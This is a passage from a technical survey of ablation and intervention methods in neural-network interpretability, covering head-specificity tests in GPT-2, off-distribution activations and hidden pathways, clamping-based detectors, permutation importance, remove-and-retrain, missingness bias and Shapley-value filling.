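With the correct hook, Huang chose the five highest-scoring heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on the two halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974.

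The evidence that these heads are specific to copying didn't hold up. Their effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger than their effect on simple addition, but random sets of heads matched or exceeded that difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a planned rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The smaller model DistilGPT2 did pass this test (p = 0.001).

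Huang used only zero ablation. Setting the chosen heads to zero did more damage than setting random heads to zero, but the extra damage may come from losing a fixed offset that later layers rely on. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) raises this concern about first-layer heads. In the model it studies, replacing those heads' outputs with averages raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

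Three of Huang's five heads are in GPT-2's first layer and a fourth is in the second. None is among the five heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies by their attention as GPT-2's main induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The early heads may do work that every task needs, which would fit the weak evidence for specificity, or zero may be a bad replacement for them. Repeating the measurement with the mean or a fitted constant would help distinguish these explanations.

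The comparison also depends on which layers the random heads come from. For a group of heads in GPT-Neo, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that random sets from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain on repeated text, compared with 63.5% for sets matched only in the number of heads. Ignoring layers would have made the chosen group look more special than it was.

A single random set isn't enough either. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, redirected the attention of selected heads in audio models to steer their answers. In one model, accuracy varied by 64.2 percentage points across five random sets of heads matched by layer. The experiment tested steering, not ablation, but it shows how misleading a single random set can be.

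Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, give a stronger example with ablation. They blocked 100 heads in a vision-language model from attending to the image, and measured how much more this lowered the probability of the right answer when the image was relevant than when it was irrelevant. One set of heads scored 0.126, while 250 random sets from the same layers averaged −0.001. Sets chosen to cause general damage scored at most 0.025, and the 100 heads that attended most to images scored −0.002. These last two controls make it unlikely that the first set scored high because blocking it disrupted the model generally or because its heads attended heavily to images.

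None of these sets matches heads on output size, so ablating a chosen head could still do more damage because it makes a larger change. *ObserverBench* (2026) addresses this by pairing each of eight selected heads with a control from the same layer with similar output size and attention. On 256 fresh prompts, mean ablation did much more damage when applied to the selected heads than to the controls, and zero ablation also did more damage to the selected heads. Adding a size-matched null for each selected head would also test whether its position is fragile, which a comparison between different heads can't do.

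## Checking what the replaced value sets off in later layers

A size-matched null can show how fragile a network is at one place, but not what the later layers compute from a particular replacement value. They may respond as they would to some other input, or in a way they never do in a normal run. In the second case, part of the ablation score reflects mechanisms the network doesn't normally use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that models may then behave erratically and be hard to interpret.

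Later layers can respond recognisably to a disturbance even when nothing in the text indicates it. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested whether models could identify such disturbances when asked. Most models reached 90% accuracy even when the disturbed sentence had only three tokens.

Most work on detecting abnormal responses concerns activation patching and similar methods, in which a researcher edits an internal value and checks whether an expected answer appears. None of the studies below measured ablation loss gaps, so applying their results to ablation is an inference.

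### Why swapped values may not fit together

Grant and colleagues prove that, for most possible shapes of the set of normal values, swapping single coordinates between normal values can produce abnormal ones. Suppose the normal values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 from the centre. No swap can go further, because each coordinate is at most 1 in size. The same limit of √2 times the radius holds for a ball in any number of dimensions.

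Their general theorem is that swaps always stay within a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Any such combination can be built by starting from a normal value and swapping in the desired coordinates one at a time. If every swap stays in the set, so does the finished combination. A solid convex shape meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

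Resample ablation is a swap of this kind, where one block of coordinates is the component's output and the other is the rest of the network's state. Components that process the same text rarely vary independently, so some of these swaps will produce abnormal combinations. But the theorem doesn't show how often this happens, how far a typical swap strays from normal combinations, or whether the later layers react.

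Grant and colleagues also tested three methods in Llama models: adding the difference between two average activations, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find directions whose values can be swapped between inputs to change the answer in a predicted way. They compared edited and normal activations by earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, edited activations were farther from normal activations than normal activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues add that this difference doesn't make the methods invalid.

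### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal values harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after the edit. Their example is the small network described earlier, in which an edit changed the answer through a normally inactive third unit.

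How to classify the damage from an edit depends on the claim. The route from the edit to the output doesn't matter if a researcher claims only that the edit can control the output, but it does matter if the claim is about how the network normally reaches its answer. Importance scores usually support the second kind of claim, so damage that arrives through a hidden pathway doesn't belong in them.

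An edit can also have an effect that the test inputs don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third answer, C, and a number supplied by the context. When the edit activates the hidden unit, the network outputs C if the context number exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, the number has to exceed 1.25. A researcher who tests only contexts below 0.75 would miss this change. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations in directions that affect later layers, and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

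*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, follows this advice. Its intervention moved the internal state by 1.5–3.6% of the state's length at an early layer and 5.3–14.3% at a late one. The late shift was at most 0.60 of the normal spread between prompts. Readers learn much more from these figures than they would if the paper had only called the intervention "small".

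One proposed safeguard is to move an edited value to the nearest point between normal values. In Grant and colleagues' network, this stops the edit from changing the answer, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both edited values end up at the midpoint of the two normal class-A values, which the network doesn't classify as A either. The safeguard also cancels the effect of both edits, even though one of them worked through a unit that is active on normal class-A inputs. As with the value 5 in the three-answer network, a point between normal values doesn't always produce a normal response.

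### The dormant-pathway dispute

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how an edit to a direction can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They combine a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which doesn't vary but would affect the output if it did. Swapping values along the sum of the two lets variation in the disconnected direction activate the dormant one.

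Their example has three hidden units. On input x the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. If the input is 1 and we swap in the value from input 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping in the third unit's value from input 5 would give the same output, but this edit leaves the third unit unchanged.

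The same thing happens with ablation. If a researcher replaces the value along this combined direction with a constant, the output is the same for every x, just as if the third unit had been ablated. Fitting the constant doesn't help, because the best constant is the mean, which still removes all the variation from the output. But replacing the first two units together with their averages does no damage. A direction can therefore have a large optimal gap even when the units it combines have a joint gap of zero.

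Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in one MLP block's activations that seemed to encode which name came first. Replacing the component along this direction with its value from another prompt reduced the score margin between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Replacing the block's entire activation increased the margin by 8%. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the part with no direct effect on the name-copying heads only lowered the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%.

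They expect such directions in most MLP blocks between two communicating components. In GPT-2 small, at least 2,304 of an MLP block's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the block's output, so there are many disconnected directions. They even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the three-unit network can equally be described as computing x − x + x, with two copies of the input and one cancellation. Under this description, the combined direction carries one of the copies, so they conclude that the edit reveals something true about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of axes is arbitrary in the small example, but reply that attention heads and MLP blocks are meaningful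 units in a transformer, and that near-perfect cancellation in so many blocks would be surprising.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the ignored part rejects clearly genuine directions. For the third unit in the small network, they calculate that a swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8 after the removal, so 20% of the effect remains. This calculation leaves the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, brings the output back to 5. This weakens the objection, although a footnote in the reply states that rescaling would strengthen it. Another form of the objection remains, because the rescaled test also gives 5 for the combined direction and so can't tell the two apart in this network. The output here depends on only one direction, whereas an MLP block in GPT-2 small has 768 output dimensions, so the test can give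 different results there.

Their remaining criticisms concern the experiments. The direction in the MLP block changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. This criticism matters less for ablation, because a loss gap includes shifts in probability that don't change the answer. They also object that Makelov and colleagues' test on factual recall fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

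### Planting hidden pathways

Neither side could check its interpretation against a known mechanism in GPT-2. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known mechanisms by building hidden pathways into four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the versions of Pythia with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each added unit measures a later MLP block's input along one direction and activates only when that value exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest value on any test prompt, so the pathways are inactive in normal runs and don't change the models' answers.

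Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, mainly on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits the other prompt in the pair. They then switched the planted pathways off. If the answer changes back, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

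In three kinds of pathway, the activity is visible in single units. It comes from new units, from one existing neuron, or from 64 existing neurons pushed beyond their normal values. In the fourth kind, 128 neurons each stay within their normal range, and only their combination is abnormal.

Liu and Chen compare detection methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 2 and 5, and two genuine ones score 3 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in one of the four pairs, 5 against 3, so the AUROC is 0.25. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin flip gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the genuine success gets the higher warning score more often than the wrong-mechanism one does.

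Their own detector looks at the later layers instead of the edited value. It has four steps:

1. Record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token in normal runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note the score margin between the two answers.
3. Run it again with each neuron clamped to its range, layer by layer. A neuron that normally lies between 0 and 2 but reaches 7 is set to 2.
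4. Divide the margin lost through clamping by the model's typical margin in normal runs.

A variant first moves each layer's activation to a flat surface fitted through the 30 most similar normal activations, which can also correct abnormal combinations. The AUROCs among successful interventions, across all models and both tasks, were:

| Warning score | Pathway visible in single units | All units within normal range |
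|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edited value to the nearest normal value | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the edited value | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of adding the abnormal part of the edit to normal inputs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance of later activations from normal | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Margin lost through clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Margin lost through clamping, with the fitted surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

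On the pronoun task, the nearest-value distance scored 0.21 to 0.46 in every model. Wrong-mechanism successes were closer to normal values than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

Changes that move an activation the same distance can also have different effects. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) found that later layers of Gemma-2-9B responded differently to changes along directions that separate contrasting features than to changes along random directions.

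Clamping does better because it tests whether the answer depends on the unusual activity, not just whether such activity exists. But the high scores for visible pathways are an upper limit, since clamping a new unit that is always silent is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. Pathways that stay within normal ranges are a harder test. For these, the fitted surface raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen, but it reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on the pronoun task.

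### Distance-based warnings in practice

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. The library flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the normal average exceeds 2. This distance scales each direction by its normal spread and accounts for correlations between directions. The library labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in reward, and pernicious otherwise.

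Both rules are doubtful for importance scores. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of normal values equals the number of dimensions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions a normal activation typically has a distance of about 64 from the average. A threshold of 2 would flag almost everything. The effect-size rule would then label a component's ablation pernicious because the component matters.

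Distance from normal values may still be useful for comparing methods. In a small artificial classifier, Grant and colleagues found that DAS alignments whose edits stayed closer to normal values worked better on unfamiliar classes, and distance explained 73% of the variation. But that result describes an alignment's average behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a particular edit used the wrong mechanism.

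### Fitted interventions and hidden pathways

Gradient descent is good at finding hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, the pathways supplied more than half the margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. They then penalized abnormal activity in GPT-2's later layers. The share fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

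A researcher could add the same penalty to the search for an optimal constant, because that constant may also switch on an unused pathway. The gap would then be somewhat larger, and the increase would indicate how much the original, smaller gap depended on abnormal activity.

### How often unmodified models show the problem

Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but they don't show how common hidden pathways are, so Liu and Chen also ran their interventions on the unmodified models. They counted the successes in which clamping removed more than a typical normal margin. These made up at most 0.8% of successes for standard methods in GPT-2 and the Pythia models.

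They also tried to provoke the problem by barring DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the main directions in which activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction barred, the restricted search still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range activity to that extent. The real signal probably extends beyond the barred directions.

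Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes crossed the threshold with one main direction barred, and 47 of 155 with four barred, or about 30% in both cases. All of them came from edits at the final token in layer 20 that pushed normally active neurons outside their ranges. The restricted search succeeded on only 6% of examples there, so these cases are rare and come from a deliberately difficult setting. Liu and Chen call them candidates because no planted pathway confirms the diagnosis and later layers may compensate for the clamping.

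The low figures elsewhere are also limited in what they can show. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single units, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range. The results are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons leaving their normal ranges, but they provide almost no evidence about abnormal combinations of activations.

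### Applying the clamping test to a loss gap

An ablation has no expected answer, so we can't class loss gaps as successes and then sort them by whether the mechanism was right. This may favour distance scores. One distance measure did badly when Liu and Chen looked only at successful interventions, but it scored between 0.53 and 0.84 when they included unsuccessful ones and asked whether a planted pathway supplied most of the margin.

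The small networks from earlier sections show what clamping could add. Suppose we clamp the raw score of "yes" to its normal range, −3 to 3, and keep any unit that is off in every normal run switched off. The gaps in nats become:

| Network | Replacement | Gap | Gap after clamping | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two answers | Resample | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.86 |
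| Two answers | Zero | 7.31 | 1.36 | 6.81 |
| Three answers | Mean | 9.81 | 0.50 | 9.05 |
| Two answers with backup | Mean | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Clamping removes most of the damage from zero ablation. It also removes the damage that mean ablation causes by switching on a third answer. It doesn't change the gap under resampling, because resampling makes the network do exactly what it normally does for the wrong input. An unchanged gap therefore doesn't rule out spoofing. In the network with a backup, clamping increases the gap, which shows that the constant had activated a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen's score counts only lost margin, so a version for loss gaps should keep the sign.

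The numbers will be less clear in a real model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component also depends on the states of other components. This dependence can hide or inflate the patched component's importance. Clamping many neurons changes those states. It also cuts off rare extreme activations in normal runs, so a researcher should measure how much clamping alone changes the unablated network's output.

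Researchers could test this directly by planting silent pathways, as Liu and Chen did, and ablating components with zero, the mean, resampled values and fitted constants. For each ablation, they would measure the KL gap with the pathways on and off. The normal output is the same either way, so the difference between the two gaps is exactly what the pathways contributed. They would check whether the change under clamping predicts that difference across components, and whether it does so better than distance does. Repeating the clamping on the 156 components of unmodified GPT-2 small, where Li and Janson have measured excess gaps, would then show how much of the excess comes from neurons leaving their normal ranges.

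## Removing the shift by retraining or conditional sampling

The checks described so far keep the replacement value and estimate the harm it does. Two other remedies aim to remove the mismatch between the replacement and the rest of the network. In conditional sampling, the researcher draws a replacement that fits everything left in place. In retraining, the researcher trains the network with parts missing, so that a missing part is no longer unfamiliar to it. Both come from work on the importance of input features, where researchers met the same problem years earlier.

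### Permutation importance

Breiman proposed permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The method shuffles one feature's values among the examples, runs the trained model again and takes the rise in loss as the feature's importance. This is resample ablation applied to an input. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected rise per example is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The same doubling occurs when a component is resampled in a linear network.

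The scores become unreliable when features depend on each other. If a dataset records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 points in which the outcome depended only on x1, while x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended little on x2. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree based its predictions on data that matched on only one of the two features, so the forests' predictions there did depend on x2. Shuffling moves many points into those corners, which inflates x2's score. In a larger simulation, forests and neural networks both ranked two correlated features above three independent ones with the same true coefficient, but a linear model did not.

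As a remedy, Strobl and co-authors suggested in 2008 drawing the new values from the feature's distribution given the other features. Hooker and Mentch compared this with two forms of retraining, one that drops the feature and one that shuffles it before fitting a new model. All three methods ranked the features in nearly the same order, and all three lower the score of any feature that the others can predict. In a linear model, the conditional score depends only on the part of the feature that the others can't predict, so a feature with an exact copy scores zero.

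Shuffling and retraining can give different results. On a set of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining. Statisticians are still working on the problem. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conditional version of the shuffling score and another based on knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations.

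### A redundant feature

A made-up example, not taken from the literature, shows what each remedy does. A model has two inputs and computes

f = x1 + (x1 − x2)²

In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The squared term is therefore zero on every real input, and the output is simply x1. Measuring damage by the average squared change in the output gives:

| Treatment of x2 | Squared error |
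|---|---|
| Shuffle it | 12 |
| Replace it with the best constant, 0 | 3 |
| Draw it from its distribution given x1 | 0 |
| Leave it out and train a new model | 0 |

Shuffling replaces x2 with an independent value z, so the output changes by (x1 − z)². The difference x1 − z is normal with variance 2, so the mean squared error, which is the average of (x1 − z)⁴, is 3 × 2² = 12. Replacing x2 with a constant c gives a mean squared error of c⁴ + 6c² + 3, which has its minimum of 3 at c = 0. Zero is also the mean of x2, so zero, mean and optimal ablation agree here. Conditional sampling always returns x1, the value x2 already had, so the output doesn't change. A new model can reproduce the output from x1 alone.

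Removing x2 loses no information, because x1 supplies all of it, so the information floor is zero. But replacing x2 with even the best constant gives it an importance of 3, which is three times the variance of the output. Replacing the model's entire output with its average would cause less error. Optimal ablation removes the 9 points of excess error that shuffling adds, but it can't remove the remaining 3, because any constant differs from x1 on most inputs, which activates the squared term.

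The zeros in the table can mislead, because x1 also scores zero under conditional sampling and retraining, where x2 can replace it. Scoring the features one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although removing both raises the error by 1. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features jointly and retraining to detect such cases. The problem with optimal ablation here is that it ranks x2 above x1, because the best constant for x1 is −0.5, which gives an error of 2.56.

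### Remove and retrain

The best-known retraining experiment is the remove-and-retrain benchmark, ROAR, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). It tests methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. (The first author is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker who wrote the critique of permutation.) Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of every image with the method being tested, replaced a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and test images, and trained a new network from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. They trained five networks for each setting to average out random variation between training runs.

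ResNet-50, an image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet images. Replacing 90% of the pixels, chosen by random ranking, reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore removed about five sixths of the original drop.

The experiment doesn't prove that this share is an artefact of the replacement. The new networks may have learned to use patterns in the remaining pixels that the original network ignored, in which case some of the original drop reflected a real dependence on the missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one whose importance scores they are testing. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone, and they vary the fraction of pixels removed partly to look for such sudden falls.

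Song, Cha and Seo also found, in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), that blurring a map of pixel importance usually improves its ROAR result, even though the blur uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. A Gaussian blur improved the mean result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a cruder smoothing filter did so in 74. For ROAD, a variant designed to correct other biases in the benchmark, the figures were 78 and 76.

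The probable reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in solid patches, which destroys more of the picture. Networks retrained on bird photographs scored 71.0% when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28.2% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Neither removal used information about a network. Retraining therefore measures how much information a removal takes from the data, which can differ from how much the original network relied on the removed pixels.

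### Missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied how image classifiers respond to ImageNet images with 16-by-16-pixel patches blacked out. As the black area grew, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original content. The network was apparently treating the black squares as part of the picture. The paper calls this missingness bias, and it closely resembles spoofing.

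The bias also made LIME's explanations unreliable. LIME estimates the importance of image regions by switching them off and on. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours, and on ResNet-50 the top regions for two colours agreed hardly more often than randomly chosen regions would. Removing the regions LIME had selected changed the network's answers about as fast as removing random ones.

Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the image patches missing reduced the bias and made its predictions much more stable. Using a vision transformer also reduced the bias. It treats an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out, so no fill colour is needed. With patches left out, the transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one, and retraining it with missing patches made little difference. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*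 (2025) still leaves patches out to reduce this bias.

An image patch can be removed entirely because attention works with any number of patches. Most internal components can't be removed this way, since omitting a head's output from the residual stream is the same as zero ablation.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, question whether such heavy remedies are necessary. They leave the classifier frozen and fit a linear correction to its raw output scores z:

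corrected scores = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on an input with missing parts matches the classifier's normal prediction on the complete input. On medical images, text and tables, this correction often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did. Built-in support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse. Their measure of bias compares only how often each class is predicted overall, so a low value doesn't show that individual predictions are right. The improvements they report in accuracy and explanations after the correction are more persuasive evidence.

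### An objection to separating the two causes

The usual argument for retraining, made by Hooker and colleagues, is that without it nobody can tell whether a drop comes from lost information or from unfamiliar inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They reply that the two causes are not distinct for a single trained model. Its confidence fell when the researcher replaced the features, and they argue that a model to which the replacement was familiar would be a different model.

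Retraining can't show how much of the damage in the original model comes from lost information and how much comes from the model's reaction to the intervention. Optimal ablation gives some evidence about this without another model, because it compares replacements that remove the same information from the same frozen network.

Hase and colleagues have a different reason for avoiding unfamiliar inputs. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but a score measured with unfamiliar inputs can partly reflect chance. Suppose a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token the model never saw during this training. The model's output then depends largely on how it was set up before training and on the random seed. The same concern applies to an ablation that gives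 later layers a combination of values they never received in training.

Their solution is to add a copy of each training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six text datasets, and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word.

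### Whether to follow the model or the data

Better sampling can't settle whether the redundant feature x2 matters when the model's formula contains it but its effect never shows up in the data. Researchers have argued about this mainly for Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features that are still unknown.

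Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that importance measures should reflect what the model computes. They treat the inputs as causes of the output, so they recommend setting some inputs by hand and drawing the rest from their usual distribution, regardless of the values set. In their example, the model is f = x1, and a second binary input, x2, always equals x1. If the researcher samples unknown features conditionally on the known ones, knowing x2 reveals x1, so x2 gets a share of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. That share is 0.25 when x1 = 1. If the researcher ignores the correlation when sampling, x2 correctly gets zero.

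Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional filling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Janzing and colleagues' method can give different explanations for models whose outputs are identical on all real inputs. Frye and colleagues show how this could hide discrimination. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on the input for sex. The original and fine-tuned networks agreed on 98.5% of people. With independent filling, the importance of sex fell to zero in the fine-tuned network, while conditional filling gave similar explanations for both.

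They also created artificial outliers by reversing the usual pattern in 5 of 20 features, and trained a model that detected all of them. Independent filling failed to rank those five features highest in about a quarter of cases with very little noise, and in two thirds with the most noise. Conditional filling made far fewer errors, probably because independent filling mixes features from different examples and so creates new outliers. This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort importance rankings, but the test's correct answer is based on how the data were made, and the model could have relied on some of the five features more than others.

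For the redundant feature, suppose both inputs equal x. Conditional filling assigns x/2 to each, and would do the same if the model were f = x1 or f = x2. Independent filling assigns x to x1 and zero to x2. The zero arises because adding x2 first raises the expected output by 1 + x² and adding it last lowers it by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. They would not cancel in a loss gap, where every change counts as damage.

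*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that restricts the hand-set inputs to realistic data, but the two sides are mostly answering different questions. An auditor who wants to know whether decisions track sex, perhaps through other inputs, needs scores that reflect relationships in the data, while someone who wants to know which input a network uses needs scores that reflect the model itself. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about explanation more generally. Ablation scores usually serve the second purpose, which means accepting the harm from unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

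Conditional sampling and retraining both answer the auditor's question. Frye and colleagues checked this on data with ten yes-or-no features about drug use. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of the features, and computed importance from the forests' accuracy. The results agreed with those from conditional sampling applied to a single forest.

### Conditional sampling inside a network

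Input features in a dataset can usually still vary when the others are held fixed, but components inside a network often barely can. Li and Janson list this among the new difficulties of studying internal components. An attention head computes its output from the residual streams it reads, so those streams fully determine the output. A sample conditioned on them is therefore the head's own output, and the ablation changes nothing. Every head would score zero, as x1 and x2 did, however much the network relied on it.

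The researcher can condition on less, as counterfactual ablation does when it keeps the sentence template and changes the names, but the score then depends on what the researcher keeps. In the earlier two-answer network, component B holds an unused copy of A's value. Sampling A conditional on B gives a gap of zero and sampling it without regard to B gives 1.36 nats, even though the network relies on A equally in both cases.

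The researcher also needs a good model of the conditional distribution, and errors in that model can create new mismatches. Hase and colleagues tested a version of conditional sampling on text, using a language model to fill in missing words and averaging the classifier's predictions over the possible completions. The method's accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best simple method. Perhaps the language model filled in words poorly because so much of the text was missing.

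### Retraining after removing a component

Retraining breaks Li and Janson's condition that everything except the ablated component stays fixed. If the two-answer network is retrained without A, the later layers can learn to read B, and the gap falls to zero. This correctly measures what the architecture can do without A, but it is wrong for the original network, which ignored B.

The score after retraining is the right one for an engineer who plans to delete a head and then continue training. But it takes a lot of compute. Five training runs for each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks would total 780 runs.

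Sridhar and colleagues' linear correction suggests a compromise that needs less computation, since it leaves the network unchanged. In the two-answer network, zero ablation gives "yes" a raw score of −15 on every input. Adding 15 restores an even split between the answers and reduces the gap from 7.31 nats to the information floor of 0.50. The correction is less successful for the redundant feature. With x2 set to zero, the output is x + x², and the best linear correction reduces the squared error from 3 to about 0.67. The error can't reach zero because adding x² makes different inputs give the same output.

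The size of W is also a practical obstacle in language models. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so W would contain about 2.5 billion numbers, far more than the number of parameters in GPT-2 small. Sridhar and colleagues warn about overfitting with many classes and suggest adjusting each score separately. On indirect object identification, a researcher could correct only the scores of the two names. Their experiments cover missing inputs, so we don't yet know whether the correction would help with ablated components.

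### Dropout

If dropout regularly sets a whole component to zero during training, later layers can learn to work without it, and zero becomes a meaningful replacement. Suppose the two-answer network is trained with A set to zero half the time and has no other source of A's information. Its best prediction when A is zero is to give each answer a probability of 0.5, so zero ablation would raise the loss by 0.50 nats instead of 7.31.

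Ordinary dropout exposes a network to many slightly damaged heads but never to a missing one, because it usually sets individual numbers to zero independently. At a rate of 10%, the chance that all 64 numbers from one GPT-2 head are zero at once is 1 in 10⁶⁴. A researcher therefore needs to know exactly what was dropped during training before treating zero as neutral.

Another problem with dropping whole components is that it encourages redundant copies of information. If B also carries A's information, the two-answer network can learn to read B whenever A is zero, and A's gap falls to zero. It may also learn to rely partly on each even when both are present. The scores would then be accurate for the new network, but they would be little help in working out how much a network trained without dropout relies on each component.

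Fine-tuning an existing network with dropout has the same drawback, even if its accuracy barely changes. In the closest comparison, Hase and colleagues trained models with missing words. Average accuracy fell by less than one point, but the measured effect of removing the words that a random search had picked as most important fell by as much as 24 points. Part of that fall may come from removing an artefact and part from the model learning to rely on more of the text, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

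## Ablating many components at once: circuits, self-repair and cancellation

Networks can contain redundant components even when trained without dropout. When a researcher ablates one of these components alone, another may partly compensate, making the first look unimportant. Redundancy therefore makes ablation scores too small, whereas a misleading replacement value usually makes them too large. Both errors can grow when a test replaces thousands of connections at once, as most circuit tests do.

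### Self-repair

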